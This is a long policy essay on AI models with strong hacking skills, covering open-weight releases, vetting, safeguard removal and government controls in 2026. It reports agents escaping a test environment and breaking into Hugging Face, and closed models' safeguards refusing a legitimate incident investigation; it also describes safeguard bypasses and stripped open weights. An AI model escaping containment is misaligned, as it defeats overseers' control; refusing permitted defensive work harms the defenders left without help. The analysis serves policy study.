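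The head start helps only if users install the fixes before it ends. For Mozilla, which can repair a browser and update it within weeks, 143 days is plenty. It is too short for hospital equipment that gets its patches after 180 days, however early in that period the manufacturer learns of the flaw. To get the most from those months, a developer should therefore prioritize the makers of widely used software that updates quickly, and give the makers of devices that are slow to update as much extra warning as it can.

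Vetting also keeps attackers away from the best model in the meantime. This probably did little to prevent the autumn's ARTEX campaigns, since most of those attackers chose cheap models and familiar methods. Vetting mattered more for writing exploits. In July, the open-weight Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models at this, so a criminal who could get only Kimi K3 was at a disadvantage.

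Some researchers doubt that the restrictions help defenders even then. One open-source security researcher told Axios that he uses the leading models to learn what attackers will soon be able to do, and that he feared limits would give defenders less warning. According to the same article, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, researchers can already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. To the extent that this is true, restricting access to Mythos harms the excluded defenders less than they fear, but it also does less to stop attackers than Anthropic hopes.

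Under its rule for Fable 5, Anthropic aims to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to allow the discovery of those they can. By that standard, the limits on the public model should loosen each time an open-weight model catches up. Outsiders can't easily check whether they do, because Anthropic decides what the filters block. Once anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, refusing Fable users something that Kimi does equally well did very little to stop criminals and inconvenienced honest users.

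## Should models with strong hacking skills be released for download?

Anthropic can tighten or loosen the limits on Fable at any time, but Moonshot can't change the limits on copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded. Moonshot therefore had to decide before November how much hacking skill it was willing to give everyone permanently.

### What a developer gives up

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes five ways open-weight models differ from closed ones. More people can get them, users can adapt them more freely and run them on their own hardware, and the developer can neither take them back nor reliably monitor their use. These properties create both the benefits and the dangers of open-weight models. For example, hospitals are attracted by the privacy of running a model on their own hardware, but that privacy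 also protects criminals who use one.

Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer cannot monitor how they use it, ban them from using it or withdraw their copy. A developer can ask Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, to take the files down, but this only prevents new downloads from that site. People who already have the files can keep using them and pass them on.

Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they come with the download, but users can remove them. CAISI found GLM-5.2's safeguards harder to bypass with prompts than those of other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already has thousands of models from which somebody has deliberately removed every safeguard, so a novice doesn't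 need to know how to do it. CFG, a European think tank, warns in *Beyond the binary* that honest users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to their own work, and that standard tests often miss the change.

Closed models' safeguards can be bypassed too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of general-purpose ways to get around those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But xAI and Google can fix the safeguards on their own servers, which updates them for every user at once.

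Licences are a poor safeguard against misuse. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review only of organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model as a service. Ransomware gangs earn less than that, and they would ignore the requirement anyway.

If a developer underestimates a model's hacking skills, it also can't restrict the copies that people have already downloaded. With a closed model, it can add a filter the same day it discovers the mistake. Tests can badly understate what a model can do, as Japan's AI Safety Institute found in its first trial of GLM-5.3. An open-weight model may also become more dangerous after its release, because people write better tools for it. But as people fix the flaws that a particular model can exploit, old copies become less useful to attackers, except against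 devices that seldom get updates.

### The marginal risk framework

None of this shows that a particular release will do much harm. A model that only explains what anyone can read on Wikipedia can't be recalled either, but it does little harm. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. They adapted their six-step framework from the way security engineers analyse threats. The example below applies it to the release of GLM-5.3.

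1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, since finding flaws and writing malware need separate analyses. Take a criminal group that uses the model to turn a browser's published fixes into exploits before users receive the update.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Skilled attackers could already do this, sometimes within hours, but experts were scarce and attackers ignored most fixes.
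3. Establish the existing defences. Browsers have several layers of protection and update themselves, and many software makers pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Epoch AI's tests provide some, because GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke into Firefox but failed against Chrome.
5. Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk. Mozilla can search its code with the same model and release updates more often. Somebody who postpones every update gains little from either.
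6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. It is unclear how many criminal groups would go to this trouble, or how many could get similar help from a closed model through a stolen account.

By this analysis, GLM-5.3 added a substantial risk for Firefox users and no demonstrated risk for Chrome users. The answer could differ for other threats. For example, a gang that breaks into dental practices with stolen passwords would gain almost nothing from a model that writes browser exploits.

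Kapoor and colleagues analyzed automated vulnerability detection in 2024 and judged the marginal risk from open models low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models for it, and automatic tools for finding flaws had existed for years. Two of them, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, said in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* that AI seemed to help cyber defenders more than attackers. They were much more worried about image generators, which people were already using to make sexual images of real women without their consent. Microsoft quickly fixed its closed image model after it produced such pictures of Taylor Swift, but nobody could do the same for downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion.

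That was a reasonable judgment of the language models of 2024, though the paper's framework has held up better than its conclusion. The paper lists the assumptions behind that conclusion: defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and the offence–defence balance would not change dramatically as models improved. Mozilla still has better access than criminals do, but a small firm that fails vetting may not. The last assumption looks doubtful for at least the next few years, because models can now write exploits much faster than owners install updates.

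The six-step framework was also never meant to settle whether to release a model. It leaves out the benefits of a release and what people lose if the model is withheld, and it can't cover risks that nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They stressed that this didn't make those studies wrong. But the studies could not, by themselves, show that open models had made people less safe.

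### Why each release looks harmless

The answer depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. In 2024, the natural comparison was with a world without capable open models. In late 2026, a developer can compare its model with others that anyone can already download, and the difference is usually much smaller.

How much hacking skill a new model adds depends on which model it is compared with. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, its earlier model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks, and the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The new model gained almost 48 percentage points over Kimi K3 but showed no gain over DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scored 85.7%.

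Both comparisons are correct, but small steps can add up without any developer taking a large one:

*total added risk = risk added by release 1 + risk added by release 2 + … + risk added by release n*

Suppose, with invented figures, that every developer refuses to publish a model that would add more than $3 million of harm a year to what existing models make possible. Developers then release ten models, each of which adds $2 million a year. All ten pass the test because each is measured against a baseline that already includes the harm from earlier releases, but together they add $20 million a year.

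Timing produces a similar problem. If somebody else is about to publish an equally capable model, a developer that waits prevents only a short period of harm:

*harm prevented by waiting = extra harm per month × months until an equal model is available*

If an equal model is due in a month, a developer that waits six months alone prevents only one month of harm. They would prevent six months of harm if they all waited that long. CFG complains that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. This discourages the careful company from waiting, because the other company's release limits how much harm its delay can prevent.

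Closed models can also be a misleading baseline. Moonshot said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). It justified releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro by saying the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But criminals can't normally use those closed models without their safeguards, and Moonshot's rule allows the best model they can use without safeguards to improve as fast as the closed ones do.

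Developers could reduce the problem by publishing comparisons of each new model with both the best model already available for download and the best one available for download on a fixed date, such as June 2026. The first comparison would show how much risk a single company could prevent by not releasing its model. The second would show how much the danger has grown since that date, which a hospital needs to know when deciding how much to spend on security.

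### The case for release

The strongest arguments for open weights concern privacy and customisation, which have little to do with hacking. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that customers have to trust a closed developer's promise of privacy, while running a model on their own machines gives them a technical guarantee. Users can also adapt an open model to a local language or a specialised job. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 altered versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models.

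Price also matters. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on a general index at $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. Many small companies would accept a score three points lower to cut their bill by 70%.

Researchers need weights because they can't study how a model works internally through a chat window. Kapoor and colleagues add that safety filters rule out some legitimate studies, such as simulations of online behavior that include insults. They also caution that some research requires more than weights. Tracing a model's biases to their source, for instance, requires the training data, which developers of open-weight models often don't release.

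The best security argument for releasing them comes from a break-in at Hugging Face. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face wanted to investigate with the leading American models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests, Axios reported, so it used GLM-5.2, which can be downloaded.

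This episode supports open weights, but it doesn't show that the newest and most capable models have to be open. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation, though it was months behind the best closed models. Faster vetting, or approval in advance, would also have helped. The case for more capable open models rests on lone testers, volunteers and others who may never get through vetting, and on old software. Baptista reports Moonshot's argument that open weights let more organisations inspect older systems that receive little attention. A closed developer with limited places would probably put such systems near the end of its list.

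Some defenders of openness also argue that the burden of proof should fall on those who want restrictions. AI Frontiers holds that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It says governments should consider both the estimated harm and how confident they can be in the estimate. It adds that developers' safeguards are only one of many protections, since banks can block suspicious payments and security firms can fix vulnerabilities. Its August 2025 claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages was much harder to maintain a year later, at least for hacking, after Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox and the first ARTEX campaigns.

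### The case against release

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and the model refused none. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", meaning that a slightly weaker model can be more dangerous than the best one if it does whatever the user asks.

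Similarly, CAISI and AISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of their offensive tasks. These results are better evidence of how easy the models are to misuse than of what a determined attacker can do. Z.ai had not trained GLM-5.2 to refuse such tasks. Refusals would have stopped some impulsive or careless users, but a skilled criminal could have used a copy altered to remove them.

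Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argued from his own company's emergency that the systems that stop one attack can also stop millions more. Papadatos called this overstated and said the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

Each man is right about some machines. When Mozilla fixes a flaw, about 200 million people can have the fix within weeks, and it stops any attack that relies on the flaw. Delangue has this kind of defence in mind. But a hospital scanner remains unprotected for six months if its manufacturer takes that long to approve an update. Delangue's company distributes open models, so he has a business reason to favour them, though he was speaking as the victim of a real attack.

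Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, and its own closed agents had broken into Hugging Face. The UK's AISI, which has no product to sell, holds a similar view and sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in the growing hacking skills of open models, The Decoder reports.

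CFG would require developers to provide credible evidence that they can manage the risks before they publish a model's weights. It proposes tiers rather than an all-or-nothing choice, with more openness for models that testers have shown to be safer. Its main reason is that evidence of harm may arrive too late, because the developer of an open-weight model, unlike a closed developer, cannot respond after seeing the first attacks.

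The two views are closer than they sound, since AI Frontiers would accept a duty to have outsiders test a frontier model before release, share the results with the government and document the decision. They mainly disagree about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. If a model adds little to what people can already download, waiting for proof of safety would deny honest users a useful tool while barely inconveniencing criminals. For the first open model with a serious new skill, caution is the better default, because a developer who delays unnecessarily can still release the model at any time, but a release can't be undone.

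### What Z.ai's two-week delay bought

GLM-5.3 was such a model. Z.ai had rewarded it in training for finding flaws, and its ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended. According to KIberblick, the model card describes the hacking skills as developing faster than expected. Z.ai therefore held back the weights for two weeks after announcing the model. Gabriel Wagner, a Beijing-based researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

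Selected partners could use GLM-5.3 in the meantime. Z.ai also promised to audit open-source projects and give their maintainers access through a programme called Open Source Shield. Its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high-severity or critical.

Two weeks is very little time to repair software. Even a partner that found a flaw on the first day had to write a fix, test it and get it onto users' machines within that time. Windows Autopatch takes about a week just to distribute a finished fix. Volunteers take much longer to fix flaws, as Anthropic's backlog of unfixed reports showed, so many of the flaws that Z.ai's models found were probably still unfixed when the weights were released.

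Z.ai also used the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. It had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Screening, monitoring and verification can work on Z.ai's own service, but they don't restrict people who run the weights elsewhere, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people used and modified the model. Outsiders could more easily judge the delay if Z.ai had tied it to a result, such as fixes for the most serious flaws, instead of a date.

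| Measure | Tried by | Effect on a downloaded copy | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying the weights | Z.ai, for two weeks | None, though fixes made during the delay last | A short wait |
| Screening and monitoring requests | Z.ai, on its own service | None | Some wrongly blocked requests |
| Training refusals in | Z.ai | Lasts until somebody removes them | Some wrongly refused requests |
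| Removing hacking material from training | Moonshot | Lowers the skill itself | Less help with security work |
| Publishing only models weaker than its own closed ones | OpenAI, in 2025 | Limits the skill itself | A less capable model |

The delay did honest users almost no harm. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, before those of the full model. Z.ai could have waited longer. GLM-5.3 was so far ahead of Kimi K3, the next-best open model in Z.ai's comparison, at writing exploits that for a while no other downloadable model could have replaced it. This advantage would not have lasted much beyond October, when DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro were both doing well on Moonshot's exploit test. A delay of two months instead of two weeks would have given software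 makers time for several rounds of updates. People who needed to run the full model themselves would have had to wait six more weeks, and Z.ai might have lost some customers to competitors.

### What Moonshot's data removal bought

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training, and its hacking ability rose steadily as that training continued. Maier explains that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the exercises the model practised on. To try to limit this ability in the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

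Moonshot then compared models trained with and without the material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Each model had three attempts to run code of its choice. The model trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released model, which was trained without it.

The loss of 9.5 percentage points is about a sixth of the model's gain over Kimi K3. It doubles the share of tasks the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can often try again. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the removal would raise the average number of attempts per success from about 1.8 to 2.4, which would take roughly 28% more computing. Real tasks vary, and some flaws may now be beyond the model. Still, the extra attempts would matter little to a criminal who pays a few dollars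 for each one.

So much hacking skill probably survived because writing an exploit depends largely on understanding code, which Moonshot wanted the model to do. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. In AISI's December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro attacked simulated networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which also suggests that the removal had a limited effect.

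The removal has a clear advantage over refusals, because a model that never learned a skill has less for anyone to unlock than one that has the skill but refuses to use it. The drawback is that professional testers who want to prove a flaw is serious also get the weaker model. Moonshot can't switch off a filter for them, as a hosted service could with refusals, though it could offer vetted users a separate version.

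Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, because few developers have shown what such a measure achieves. If others did the same, researchers could learn whether removing more material would reduce hacking skill further without harming ordinary programming. Moonshot's restraint did less to limit misuse because its rivals had not matched it. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 4.7 points higher than the released Kimi on the same test, so an attacker could recover about half of the lost 9.5 points by downloading it instead.

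## What have governments done to limit misuse?

Moonshot had no way to make DeepSeek also remove hacking material from its training data. A government can hold competitors to the same rule, but only if it has authority over them. In 2026 the United States took the strongest action against AI models, while most of the capable open-weight models came from China.

The American government arranged to test models before their release, used export law to cut off access to two of them, and restricted the chips that Chinese developers need. California, New York and the European Union have laws on how developers must manage risk.

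### Testing before release

The US Commerce Department already tested some models by agreement with their developers. In May it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump was expected to go further with an executive order on 21 May, but he postponed it because he feared it would hinder America's lead over China. The administration reportedly considered compulsory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*.

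The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order he signed on 2 June, told agencies to set up a voluntary process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency uses the tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
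4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

This part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence for developing or publishing a model. A developer that does not take part faces no penalty, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that it might struggle more to win government contracts or become a trusted partner.

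On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete but did not say what it contained or who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials went through it with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that officials did not intend to publish it.

Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended those meetings. They told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*) that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, though it defines neither term clearly. While officials from several agencies review a model, its developer keeps it in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release, which makes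 the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix problems.

The framework excluded open-weight models, including American ones. Testing before release matters most for these models, because the developer can't restrict copies that people have already downloaded.

The framework's exclusion of open-weight models may not last. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding these models, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that open models would be added once they reached the frontier. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and there is no public confirmation that the White House has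 made the change.

If it did, the rule would still depend on when a model counts as having reached the frontier. GLM-5.3 was behind the best closed models when Z.ai published it, yet it could break into Firefox. A threshold based on capability would cover such a model, but one based on rank among competitors might not.

Adding open models to the framework would also do little about Chinese ones, because it depends on cooperation. A lobbyist told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. Governments can test a Chinese model without the developer's help once it is available, but they can't delay its release. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment on 23 July, according to Woodward and Rogoyski,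 which gave defenders a few days' warning at most before the weights were due.

Secrecy also causes problems. Fortune (2026) reported that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did. In September a coalition from the left and right called for the government to publish the framework, and Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them. That is a weaker reason to hide who has to take the test, how long it lasts and what happens after a bad result.

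A review can also use up some of the defenders' head start. If a government review had kept Mythos Preview from outside defenders for another 30 days while competitors continued their work, its lead over downloadable models would have fallen from 143 days to 113. Government agencies could use those 30 days to protect their own systems, but a browser maker couldn't start fixing its software. Giving a few software makers access during the review would avoid much of this loss.

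Britain's AISI also tests models before release, on a voluntary basis. Levi and colleagues consider its role more institutionalised than the American one. The institute publishes many of its findings, including those on open-weight models, so a hospital or software company can use them to plan.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after signing an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, the administration imposed it on one company, Anthropic. A letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which it had released on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide.

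The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the researchers had obtained only routine defensive work. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the single example of exploit code.

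Anthropic's account is more specific, and others could check it by testing the models it names. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published its evidence. The quick settlement fits Anthropic's version better, because a company could hardly have fixed a complete failure of its safeguards in under three weeks.

The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly sent such "is-informed" letters to chip makers about specific Chinese customers that might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. The Anthropic letter, which the department did not publish, was unprecedented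 because it covered every foreign national.

The directive also changed what counts as an export. Woodward and Rogoyski report that lawyers saw it as the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running model, rather than against shipments of chips or transfers of weights. Previously, foreigners' use of American software over the internet had not generally counted as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could now break the rules if its foreign staff used a controlled model, or even if one of its automated systems sent the model a request.

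In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule did not cover open-weight models. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main requirements took effect, but kept the legal powers behind it.

Access came back in stages:

- **26 June:** The government let a set of American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again.
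- **30 June:** It lifted the controls on both models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change, as Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned for users around the world, after 18 full days without it.

Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a stricter filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, tell it promptly about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and provide computing power for official tests.

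Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging such discoveries. The draft scale has four criteria: how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. With an agreed scale, both sides would have known which facts mattered, though they could still have disagreed about them.

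A government that hears of a possible flaw in a powerful model may reasonably want to suspend access while it checks. The directive's main fault was that it decided whom to block by nationality. Read literally, it would have blocked a British engineer protecting a hospital but not an American fraudster. The case for using nationality is stronger for spies, though a spy could still use an American's account.

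Critics can also point out that open-weight models remained available. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that matched the reported findings, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the same month. Anyone could therefore get the help described in Amazon's report elsewhere, which is a good objection to banning that behaviour. But the objection is a poor one against restricting Mythos 5 in general, because GLM-5.2 was no substitute for it at writing exploits. It would have been much stronger by late August, when GLM-5.3 became available for download.

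The directive also hurt allies, who received no exemption at first. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States ran GPS and could deny other countries the service, so Europe spent billions on its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. Few countries can afford to train a frontier model, so many will probably turn to open-weight models. The directive was meant to keep dangerous abilities under control, but it may have increased demand for models that nobody can switch off.

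Informal control continued after the models returned. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in mid-July that the administration was choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This gives an elected government a say in decisions that private companies would otherwise make alone. But the White House has published no criteria for these choices, and a company it turns down has no obvious place to appeal.

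### Limits on chips and rented computers

The United States tries to slow Chinese developers by limiting the computing power available for training. It targets computing power because advanced chips come from a few factories and are hard to hide in large numbers, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights in hours. Unlike the June directive, these limits can affect open-weight models, but only by hindering their training.

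US policy on chip exports both loosened and tightened during 2026. In January, the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Officials now decide case by case. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and the applicant must list remote users that are based in any of eight countries, including China and Russia, or owned by companies there. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* adds that the policy came with a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume.

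Other chips remained under tighter control. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the bureau confirmed on 31 May that a Chinese company needs a licence for advanced chips even if they go to a subsidiary in another country. But the company could still rent time on someone else's chips. The House of Representatives had voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close this gap.

The Commerce Department then issued a rule, effective 19 November, that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule applies to the chips and data centres, which are easier to find than a distant customer.

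The model of training costs by Pilz and colleagues, with the rates they cite, suggests that a developer that loses half its computing power falls roughly six and a half months further behind. A developer now five months behind the leaders would then be almost a year behind, which would give software makers more than twice as long to find and fix flaws before attackers could download a model with the same skills.

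That estimate is optimistic. A developer short of computing power can find ways to need less of it, for instance by training on another model's answers, and it may have bought chips before the rule took effect. More importantly, if the rule slows Moonshot and Z.ai but leaves DeepSeek with enough chips, the lag depends on DeepSeek.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, the company most directly affected, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. With yearly releases instead of one every six months, its newest model would be six months old on average rather than three. The average delay from this effect alone would therefore be three months, which is useful but modest.

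The rule came too late to affect Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could already download. It also doesn't stop criminals from running existing models, which takes far less computing power than training one. Other developers could still release models in place of those the rule prevents, because an American developer can train a model on as many chips as it can afford and then publish the weights.

Restrictions on China's access to chips burden people who have nothing to do with hacking. Data centres in third countries have to check more of their customers, and ordinary Chinese businesses may lose access to chips they would have used for medicine or education. Small companies elsewhere that rely on cheap Chinese models will get improvements later. These losses are easier to justify if the government uses the extra months to speed up the repair of security flaws, since a later model could otherwise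 exploit the same ones.

### Laws on frontier developers

The directive was sudden and secret partly because Congress had not passed a law defining when the government may stop the release of a model. Anthropic wants the government to have that power, as long as the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would go further than the June order by making Energy Department evaluations of advanced AI systems mandatory. Hawley welcomed the order but told Roll Call that he "would go farther". Two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, called on Congress to make the order's reviews mandatory.

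Anthropic circulated its own draft AI safety bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

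A court hearing would have protected Anthropic's customers in June, since the government would have had to defend its evidence before anyone lost access. But the proposed standard works poorly for hacking, because a model that helps criminals break into thousands of small businesses may do great harm without any single catastrophe being imminent. The standard is hardest to meet for open-weight models, because the government would have to prove the danger before publication, when no one has been harmed yet.

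California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fines for large developers can reach $1 million per violation.

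The law has no exemption for open weights, but its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most of the attacks seen so far. A single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also be acting without meaningful human oversight. If a ransomware gang directed an AI agent against a chain of dental practices, the attack would meet neither condition. Even when a risk meets the definition, the law requires the developer to plan and report but doesn't require it to withhold the model.

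New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws place almost no burden on honest users because they seldom change what a model will do. Their main benefit is the information they provide. An incident report from one developer can warn others, and a published plan lets outsiders check whether the company kept its promises.

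The European Union's AI Act is more demanding. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the authorities;
- protect the model and its equipment against theft and attack.

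These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act exempts developers from certain paperwork if they publish a model under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses systemic risk. The developer of a powerful open-weight model therefore has to assess what people might do with a copy it can't monitor. Refusals that users can easily remove should count for little in that assessment, and removing dangerous skills from the weights should count for more.

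The Act also applies to foreign companies that put a model on the European market, including by offering it for download. Companies with European customers have a strong reason to comply, but a company that earns nothing in Europe could ignore a fine, and blocking its website would not keep its weights off other sites. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights are already public, the order could stop only new downloads from sites that comply.

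Honest users would probably face delays. A developer might release a model in Europe later than elsewhere, or not at all, if it finds the assessment too burdensome. European defenders would then have to wait for tools that attackers could obtain through an account in another country.

### How the measures compare

| Measure | Does it reach open-weight models? | Does it reach foreign developers? | What does it cost honest users? |
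|---|---|---|---|
| US review framework | Excluded in August, with no confirmed change since | Only if they volunteer | A wait of up to 30 days |
| June export directive | No | No | Everyone lost Fable 5 for 18 days |
| Chip controls | Only future ones, by slowing their training | Yes, if they depend on restricted chips | More customer checks and later improvements to cheap models |
| California and New York laws | Yes | On paper, but enforcement abroad is hard | Very little |
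| EU AI Act | Yes, with full duties for systemic risk | Yes, if they offer the model in the EU | Possible delays in Europe |

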